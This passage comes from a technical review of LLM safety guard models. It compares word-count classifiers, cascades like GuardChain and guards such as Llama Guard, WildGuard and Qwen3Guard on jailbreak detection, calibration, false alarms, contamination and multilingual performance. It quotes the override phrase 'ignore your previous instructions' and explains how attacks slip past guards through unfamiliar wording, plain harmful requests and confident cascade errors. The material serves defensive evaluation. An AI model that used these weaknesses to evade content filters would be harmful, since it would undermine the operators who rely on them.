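| DeBERTa with LoRA | 0.963 | 0.645 | 48% | $7.68 |
| Gemma 2B with LoRA | 0.974 | 0.795 | 67% | $13.54 |

On prompts from sources also used in training, a classifier based on word counts worked almost as well as a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters. This result partly reflects how the test was built. Many jailbreaks are scripts that people copy and alter, so a random split puts near-copies of the same script in both the training and test sets, and a classifier can succeed by recognizing phrases.

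On unseen sources, every word-count classifier fell below an F1 of 0.43. Several of the new collections, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, consist mostly of direct harmful requests and contain few of the familiar scripts. A classifier that has learned to look for "ignore your previous instructions" finds nothing suspicious in a plain request for a bomb recipe. (When attackers disguised their spelling, the word-count classifiers held up better than either fine-tuned model.)

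F1 is a poor measure for the second test because 3,196 of its 3,296 prompts are attacks, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.985. The published precision and recall imply that the SVM wrongly flagged about 7 of the 100 safe prompts and Gemma about 22, so Gemma's higher recall comes partly from flagging prompts more readily. With only 100 safe prompts, it's hard to compare the classifiers at an equal false positive rate, but a threshold difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 27% and 67%.

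The costs probably exaggerate the advantage of word counts, because Majhi and colleagues multiplied a machine's hourly price by the time it took to process one prompt alone. A busy service would process many prompts at once on a GPU, which lowers the cost of each one. Even the most expensive option in the table, at $13.54 per million prompts, is cheap compared with running a large chat model.

Ready-made guards showed the opposite pattern. WildGuard had an F1 of 0.709 on the familiar sources and 0.899 on the unseen ones, and an IBM guard with 2 billion parameters scored 0.757 and 0.901. Neither had been trained on this study's data, so they were worse than the SVM at recognizing the study's jailbreak scripts, but their broader training helped them with plainly harmful requests. This is probably the most relevant comparison in the study for an operator that doesn't know what attackers will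 try next.

Llama Guard 3 1B scored zero on every version of the test. Majhi and colleagues call this correct behavior, arguing that jailbreak scripts fall outside its harm categories. That might explain the result on the scripts, but direct requests for dangerous instructions fall well within those categories. A mistake in the template or in reading the output seems a more likely cause, so the score shouldn't be held against the guard.

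### Why confident mistakes defeat a cascade

Since low-compute classifiers handle familiar prompts well, an operator could put one in front of a larger guard in a cascade. The classifier blocks messages with high scores, passes those with low scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to the guard.

Majhi and colleagues built a cascade called GuardChain. A list of fixed text patterns catches some prompts first, and LightGBM scores the rest. GuardChain blocks prompts that score above 0.65 and lets through those below 0.35. Anything in between goes to Mamba-130M, a small language model that uses a running memory instead of attention.

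| System | F1, familiar sources | F1, unseen sources |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 0.412 |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| GuardChain | 0.911 | 0.573 |

On familiar sources, the cascade did worse than either of its models alone. The text patterns seem to be the cause, because patterns and LightGBM without Mamba scored 0.909. The patterns classified 18% of the prompts before either model ran, and evidently got many of those wrong. The cascade was also slower than Mamba alone, at 33 milliseconds per prompt compared with 24, but it cost less because it rarely needed a GPU.

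On the unseen sources, the patterns and LightGBM missed 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks, or 72%. The full cascade caught 397 of these, so LightGBM must have been unsure about at least those, although Majhi and colleagues describe all 2,307 as confident errors that bypassed Mamba. The other 1,910, about 60% of all the attacks, got through. Mamba on its own missed only 2.5%, so nearly all of the 1,910 must have scored below 0.35 and never reached it.

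A cascade's recall is

*b* + *e* × *r*

where *b* is the share of attacks that the first stages block, *e* is the share they send on, and *r* is the second model's recall on those. Even a perfect second model can't raise the total above *b* + *e*. In GuardChain's case, this ceiling was only slightly higher than the 40% of attacks it caught, and a better model than Mamba would have made almost no difference.

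This arrangement depends on the first model being unsure when it is wrong, but a word-count classifier often isn't. It has no weight for a word it never saw in training, so it ignores that word and scores the prompt on the rest. If the remaining words are ordinary ones that mostly appeared in safe prompts, the score will be low, with no sign that the classifier skipped the most important part of the message.

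Widening the uncertain band helps somewhat. Majhi and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.478 on unseen sources when they sent on only prompts that scored between 0.45 and 0.55, and 0.573 with the wider band. Widening it further would catch more attacks, but it would also send more ordinary messages to the expensive model, which the cascade is meant to avoid.

Another option is to let the first model block messages but never pass them. This prevents it from confidently passing attacks, but it also removes nearly all the savings, because most messages to a chatbot are harmless and a cascade saves money mainly by passing them quickly.

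Mamba's F1 of 0.981 may be inflated. All its results come from one trained version, and the description of its jailbreak training data doesn't rule out the five collections that were supposed to be unseen. Gemma scored 0.997 on the same test after training on all nine collections, so prior exposure could explain much of Mamba's score. Mamba also wrongly flagged about 41 of the 100 safe prompts. It would be easy to find a replacement second stage with fewer false alarms, but it would have the same upper limit.

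Using a better first model is the more promising fix. A small encoder or chat-model guard is trained on far more text than any word-count classifier, and it can sometimes recognize a dangerous request phrased in unfamiliar words. Whichever model comes first, an operator can send the larger guard a random sample of the messages that the first model confidently lets through. If the larger guard flags many of them, the cascade is missing attacks that can't be detected from the first model's scores.

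## Thresholds, false alarms and unfamiliar prompts

An operator who blocks messages with high scores, passes those with low scores and double-checks the rest needs to know how likely a message with a given score is to be unsafe. A guard is calibrated if its scores match those probabilities, so that about 80% of the messages it scores around 0.8 are unsafe. An accurate guard can still be badly calibrated. If it scored every unsafe message 0.51 and every safe one 0.49, it would make no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5, but its scores would be far from the actual rates of 100% and 0%.

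### Most guards are too confident

In the main study of guard calibration, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and measured expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is based on a guard's confidence in its verdict, whether safe or unsafe, so a score of 0.2 for "unsafe" counts as 80% confidence in "safe". Testers group the verdicts by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

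Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts. For 80 of them, its average confidence is 97%, and 85% are right. For the other 20, its average confidence is 70%, and 65% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 12 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5, or 10.6%.

Every guard in the study had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10%. WildGuard had the lowest on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. On WildGuardTest's prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence.

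Training keeps pushing a guard's scores toward the extremes even after the guard gets nearly every training example right, because the loss on a correct verdict still falls from 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.01 at 0.99. The guard makes more mistakes on unfamiliar text, but its scores stay extreme.

*Safety Reconstructed* also attributes the problem to shortcuts. A guard trained only to predict one verdict token can rely on a few telling words. When the researchers revealed XSTest prompts a little at a time, existing guards' scores often jumped from low to near certainty at a single alarming phrase. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own guard, hides some of the words in a message and tries to fill them in, once assuming the message is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. Its score depends on which assumption predicts the hidden words better. Its average ECE was 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard,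 but by default it does this with three sets of hidden words, so it makes six predictions per message instead of one.

Scores can also depend on things that shouldn't matter. Liu and colleagues asked Llama Guard 3 to judge a blank reply, which can't be harmful. The average probability it gave to "safe" was 63% when the user's prompt was safe and 16% when it was unsafe. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 8B's scores shift between paraphrases of the same reply, and that smaller guards are even less consistent. Training guards to score paraphrases alike also improved their calibration.

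### Adjusting the scores afterward

The simplest way to correct a guard's confidence is temperature scaling, which divides both verdict logits by a constant T before the softmax. Developers choose T using labeled examples. If the "unsafe" logit is 4 higher than the "safe" one, the score is 0.98. With a T of 2, the gap shrinks to 2 and the score to 0.88. The order of the scores stays the same, and so does every verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so temperature scaling doesn't fix wrong verdicts at that threshold. Na used it to cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 2-billion-parameter image-and-text guard from 4.3% to 1.5%.

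Contextual calibration needs no labeled examples. The developer gives the guard a blank message, divides each label's probability on a real message by its probability on the blank one, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 9.5% probability of "unsafe", so a real prompt that scored 0.10 would score 0.51 after calibration. This has the same effect on verdicts as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.095.

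The table shows average ECE, in percent, before and after each repair.

| Guard | Prompts | With temperature | With blank message | Replies | With temperature | With blank message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| MD-Judge | | | | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

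Neither method helped much, and the blank-message method sometimes made results much worse. WildGuard gives a blank prompt only a 0.5% probability of "unsafe", so the method in effect lowered its threshold to that level, which probably explains the jump from 14.4% to 24.1%. Adjusting the temperature might have worked better with more suitable data. Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature on XSTest and used it for every other benchmark, whereas an operator could choose one using its own messages.

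A perfectly calibrated guard loses its calibration when the share of harmful messages changes. If half the messages in the calibration data are harmful, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a message is unsafe. In traffic with 999 safe messages for every harmful one, the same score means odds of 4 to 999, or a probability of 0.4%.

### A million prompts, a thousand of them harmful

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its guard has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The guard catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful prompts. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 safe ones, or 49,950, so under 2% of the prompts it flags are harmful. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 420 hours to review them all.

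The other rows of the table use made-up but plausible figures. The stricter threshold lowers recall to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.5%. The second check is another guard that reviews only the flagged prompts and confirms 90% of the harmful ones.

| Setup | Harmful prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| Stricter threshold | 600 | 4,995 | 10.7% |
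| Second check that wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms | 720 | 2,498 | 22.4% |
| Second check that wrongly confirms 30% of false alarms | 720 | 14,985 | 4.6% |

The second check looks better than the stricter threshold if the two guards make unrelated mistakes. The last row is probably more realistic, because a safe prompt that one guard flags by mistake is more likely than average to be flagged by another.

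A stricter threshold can reduce false alarms only if some of the guard's scores fall between the old threshold and the new one. Na found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. With its false positive rate held at 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

An operator can also send the guard's least confident verdicts to a second check, whether or not they are flags. Na's own guard had an error rate of 17.2% on all cases, which fell to 5.5% when it referred the least confident half. That implies an error rate of about 29% on the referred cases, so low confidence was a useful sign of mistakes. But referring half of all traffic would be very expensive. The confidence cutoff may also stop working when the guard's inputs change. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that a guard trained without a calibration penalty scored well on the cases it kept, but kept far fewer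 cases on new kinds of input.

If about 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, a guard with 80% recall needs a false positive rate of about 0.08% for half its flags to be right. Public tests are too small to measure a rate that low. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, and a guard with a false positive rate of 1.2% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Operators can get a good estimate from their own traffic without labeling it. If harm is known to be rare and the guard flags 5% of messages, nearly all of those flags must be false, so the false positive rate is close to 5%.

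Another approach is to make false alarms less disruptive. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, describe GuardAdvisor, a guard that warns the chat model instead of blocking. When it detects a risk, the software adds the guard's explanation to the user's prompt, and the chat model answers the expanded prompt. A user whose harmless question triggers an alarm may still get a useful answer, but the chat model can also give a harmful answer to a risky prompt despite the warning.

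Huang and colleagues estimate that this adds 2% to 3% to response time when 0.1% of prompts are harmful. They seem to count a second run of the chat model only for harmful prompts, but GuardAdvisor gets about 5% of harmless prompts wrong. If those trigger a second run too, the added delay would be two or three times as long.

### Safe prompts that sound dangerous

A guard model's false positive rate varies widely between kinds of safe prompt, which a single overall figure does not show. *Safety Reconstructed* reports results on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 8B let through 94.8% of them, WildGuard 77.0% and a 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 27.9%. In the *WildGuard* paper's trial with Tulu-2, adding the guard led to refusals of 0.4% of harmless prompts, but WildGuard was trained on prompts made in a similar way.

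Larger Qwen3Guard models did better on PHTest, letting through 68.1% of its alarming-looking prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 76.2% at 4 billion and 80.2% at 8 billion. ShieldGemma 27B had the best score, 98.0%, largely because it flags so little. Its average F1 was only 35.7 on the paper's six tests with both safe and unsafe content.

Training can make a guard flag too many harmless prompts, and more varied training can reduce the problem. After ordinary fine-tuning, GuardAdvisor caught 97.8% of harmful test prompts but got 31% of harmless ones wrong. Huang and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning, using harmless prompts from new sources and a better balance of categories. Errors on harmless prompts fell to 5%, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, to 86.0%. They don't report AUPRC, so it is unclear how much of the change came from ranking harmful prompts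 above harmless ones more reliably and how much from flagging fewer prompts overall.

### Is Llama Guard 3 lax or severe?

Elesedy and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 8B on three public tests, and Huang and colleagues ran it on a mixture of their own in April 2026.

| Test | Safe items wrongly flagged | Unsafe items caught |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3% | 52% |
| ToxicChat | 2% | 21% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% | 79% |
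| Huang and colleagues' mixture | 43% | 96% |

Anyone who saw only the first row would call this guard lax, and anyone who saw only the last would call it severe.

The BeaverTails result makes sense because the dataset defines unsafe content broadly, and Llama Guard 3 marks much of that content safe under Meta's narrower rules. Content that the annotators labeled safe is safe under almost any policy, so the guard has little to flag by mistake.

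Huang and colleagues' test contains only user prompts, 5,711 harmless and 3,063 harmful. The harmless prompts include 700 with deliberate noise, such as typos, and 1,000 that test a chatbot's honesty about its limits, such as requests for live weather. A language model graded the guards' answers.

Some of the labels look wrong. The paper lists all 1,725 WildGuardTest prompts as harmless, although nearly half of them are harmful. If the graders used those labels, they would have penalized guards for correctly flagging roughly 790 prompts, or 14% of the "harmless" total. That would explain at most a third of Llama Guard 3's false alarms, and probably less, because WildGuard detects most of those harmful prompts yet scored 91.7% on the harmless part of the test.

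The choice of prompts can't explain the rest of the difference, because the 3,063 harmful prompts in Huang and colleagues' test include 362 from ToxicChat and 522 from the OpenAI Moderation set. At the recall Elesedy and colleagues measured, Llama Guard 3 would miss about 396 of these 884, but in Huang and colleagues' test it missed only about 120 of all 3,063. The guard must have given different verdicts on many of the same messages, or the graders read its answers differently.

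Huang and colleagues graded Llama Guard 3's written output instead of its verdict-token probability. Differences in the template or category list may also have affected the result, as they may have affected the model's conflicting ToxicChat scores. Llama Guard 4 also got 36% of harmless prompts wrong, while WildGuard and Granite Guardian each got about 8% wrong. This suggests a problem with how the test handled Meta's format, so the 43% error rate is weak evidence that Llama Guard 3 would block nearly half of a product's harmless prompts.

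### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. All nine guards with separate results for the two sets were less accurate on the new prompts. The drop ranged from 6.5 percentage points for a 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian to 57.2 for Qwen3Guard 8B.

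Comparing accuracy across the two sets is misleading because about 93% of the new prompts are labeled harmful, compared with about 62% of the public ones. A guard that flags very little will have much lower accuracy on the new set even if it behaves the same way on both. The table's estimates of how many harmful prompts each guard caught correct for this, assuming that each guard passed the same share of safe prompts in both sets.

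| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new | Errors on safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% | 4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% | 12% |
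| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% | 6% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% | 10% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% | 8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% | 9% |

Nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop comes from the different mix of prompts, since it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. The mix accounts for almost none of Qwen3Guard's drop, because that model caught about nine in ten harmful public prompts but three in ten new ones.

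Young suggests that some guards may have trained on the public prompts, a problem known as contamination. This is plausible because many of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, and Qwen3Guard came out in 2025. But Young concedes that the test can't prove it. The new prompts differ from the public ones in style as well as age, so a guard not trained on the public prompts could still do worse on the new ones. A better test would use new prompts in the same style as the old ones.

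A drop of 57 points is too large to be due to chance. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, so only the smallest drop, Granite Guardian's, could easily be noise. A bigger problem is that Young wrote the new prompts to get past guards, so they may be harder than typical attacks.

Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. The published examples include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and a plea to a shop to accept a late return after a death in the family. The first asks for ordinary safety advice, and the second might at most break the shop's own rules, which the guards had not been given. Young reports very good agreement between annotators, but they can agree on a label that a guard's policy doesn't support. Most of the new prompts remain unpublished to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't relabel them to see how much of the drop would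 remain.

I would expect the unfamiliar style and the debatable labels to account for much of Qwen3Guard's drop, with contamination a possible addition.

Young recommends considering the two steadiest guards where new attacks are likely, but both did poorly on the new prompts, catching about half the harmful ones and misclassifying more than a third of the safe ones. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B caught almost as many harmful prompts and misclassified about a third as many safe ones.

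### When the smaller sibling wins

In Young's test, the smaller version had higher overall accuracy than the larger one in two model series. Llama Guard 3 1B scored 59.9% and the 8B version 48.4%, while ShieldGemma 2B scored 62.4% and the 9B version 54.7%. Young suggests that larger models may overfit their training data.

The Llama Guard result is mostly due to the test's high share of harmful prompts, about 65%. A guard that flagged every prompt would have been more accurate than seven of the ten guards. The 1B version flags far more prompts than the 8B version, which helps on this test but would be a serious problem in ordinary traffic, because it wrongly flags 36% of safe prompts. If half the prompts were harmful, the two versions would be almost tied, at 61% and 60% accuracy.

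ShieldGemma 2B's advantage over the 9B version is more convincing, because it caught 45% of harmful prompts overall, against 32% for the 9B version, and made only slightly more errors on safe ones. However, when Young tried seven prompt templates, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Young did not test the 9B version in that experiment, and a different template might have reversed the order. Qwen3Guard's accuracy changed by only one percentage point across the same templates.

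Two of the guards also sometimes answered the user instead of giving a verdict, the Nemotron guard in 13.6% of its outputs and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. An operator who reads the probability of the verdict token or uses a classification head avoids this text, but the score may still be wrong.

### Errors by language

A guard that works well in English can fail in other languages. *Shieldstral* compares ten guards on two multilingual collections, one covering 17 languages and the other 28. The table gives F1 for six of the guards.

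| Guard | English prompts | Spanish prompts | Arabic prompts | Indonesian prompts | Arabic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 91.4 | 80.8 | 33.5 | 41.8 | 60.6 |
| Shieldstral 3B | 91.4 | 86.8 | 77.9 | 55.5 | 87.1 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 90.1 | 88.0 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 88.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety 4B | 88.7 | 85.5 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 88.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.7 | 87.2 | 83.9 | 78.5 | 88.6 |
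| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 74.6 | 65.1 | 87.6 |

F1 scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, because the collections don't all cover the same languages and the share of harmful items may vary. Comparing guards within one language avoids this problem. WildGuard tied for first on English prompts but scored 50 points below gpt-oss-safeguard on the same Arabic prompts, presumably because its training data is mostly English. Shieldstral also tied for first in English but fell well behind in Indonesian, a weakness its developers acknowledge.

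Most guards did much better on Arabic replies than on Arabic prompts, so an operator with Arabic-speaking users may get more protection from an output guard. F1 alone doesn't distinguish missed harms from false alarms, so an operator needs both rates for each language and may also need a separate threshold for each language.

These scores also don't separate dialects within a language, or prompts that mention a particular religion, ethnicity or sexuality. An overall false positive rate can hide such differences. If one group sends one in twenty of all safe messages, and a guard wrongly flags 24% of that group's and 4% of everyone else's, its overall rate is 5%. Testers can check for this by writing pairs of harmless messages that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention, then comparing how often the guard flags each version.
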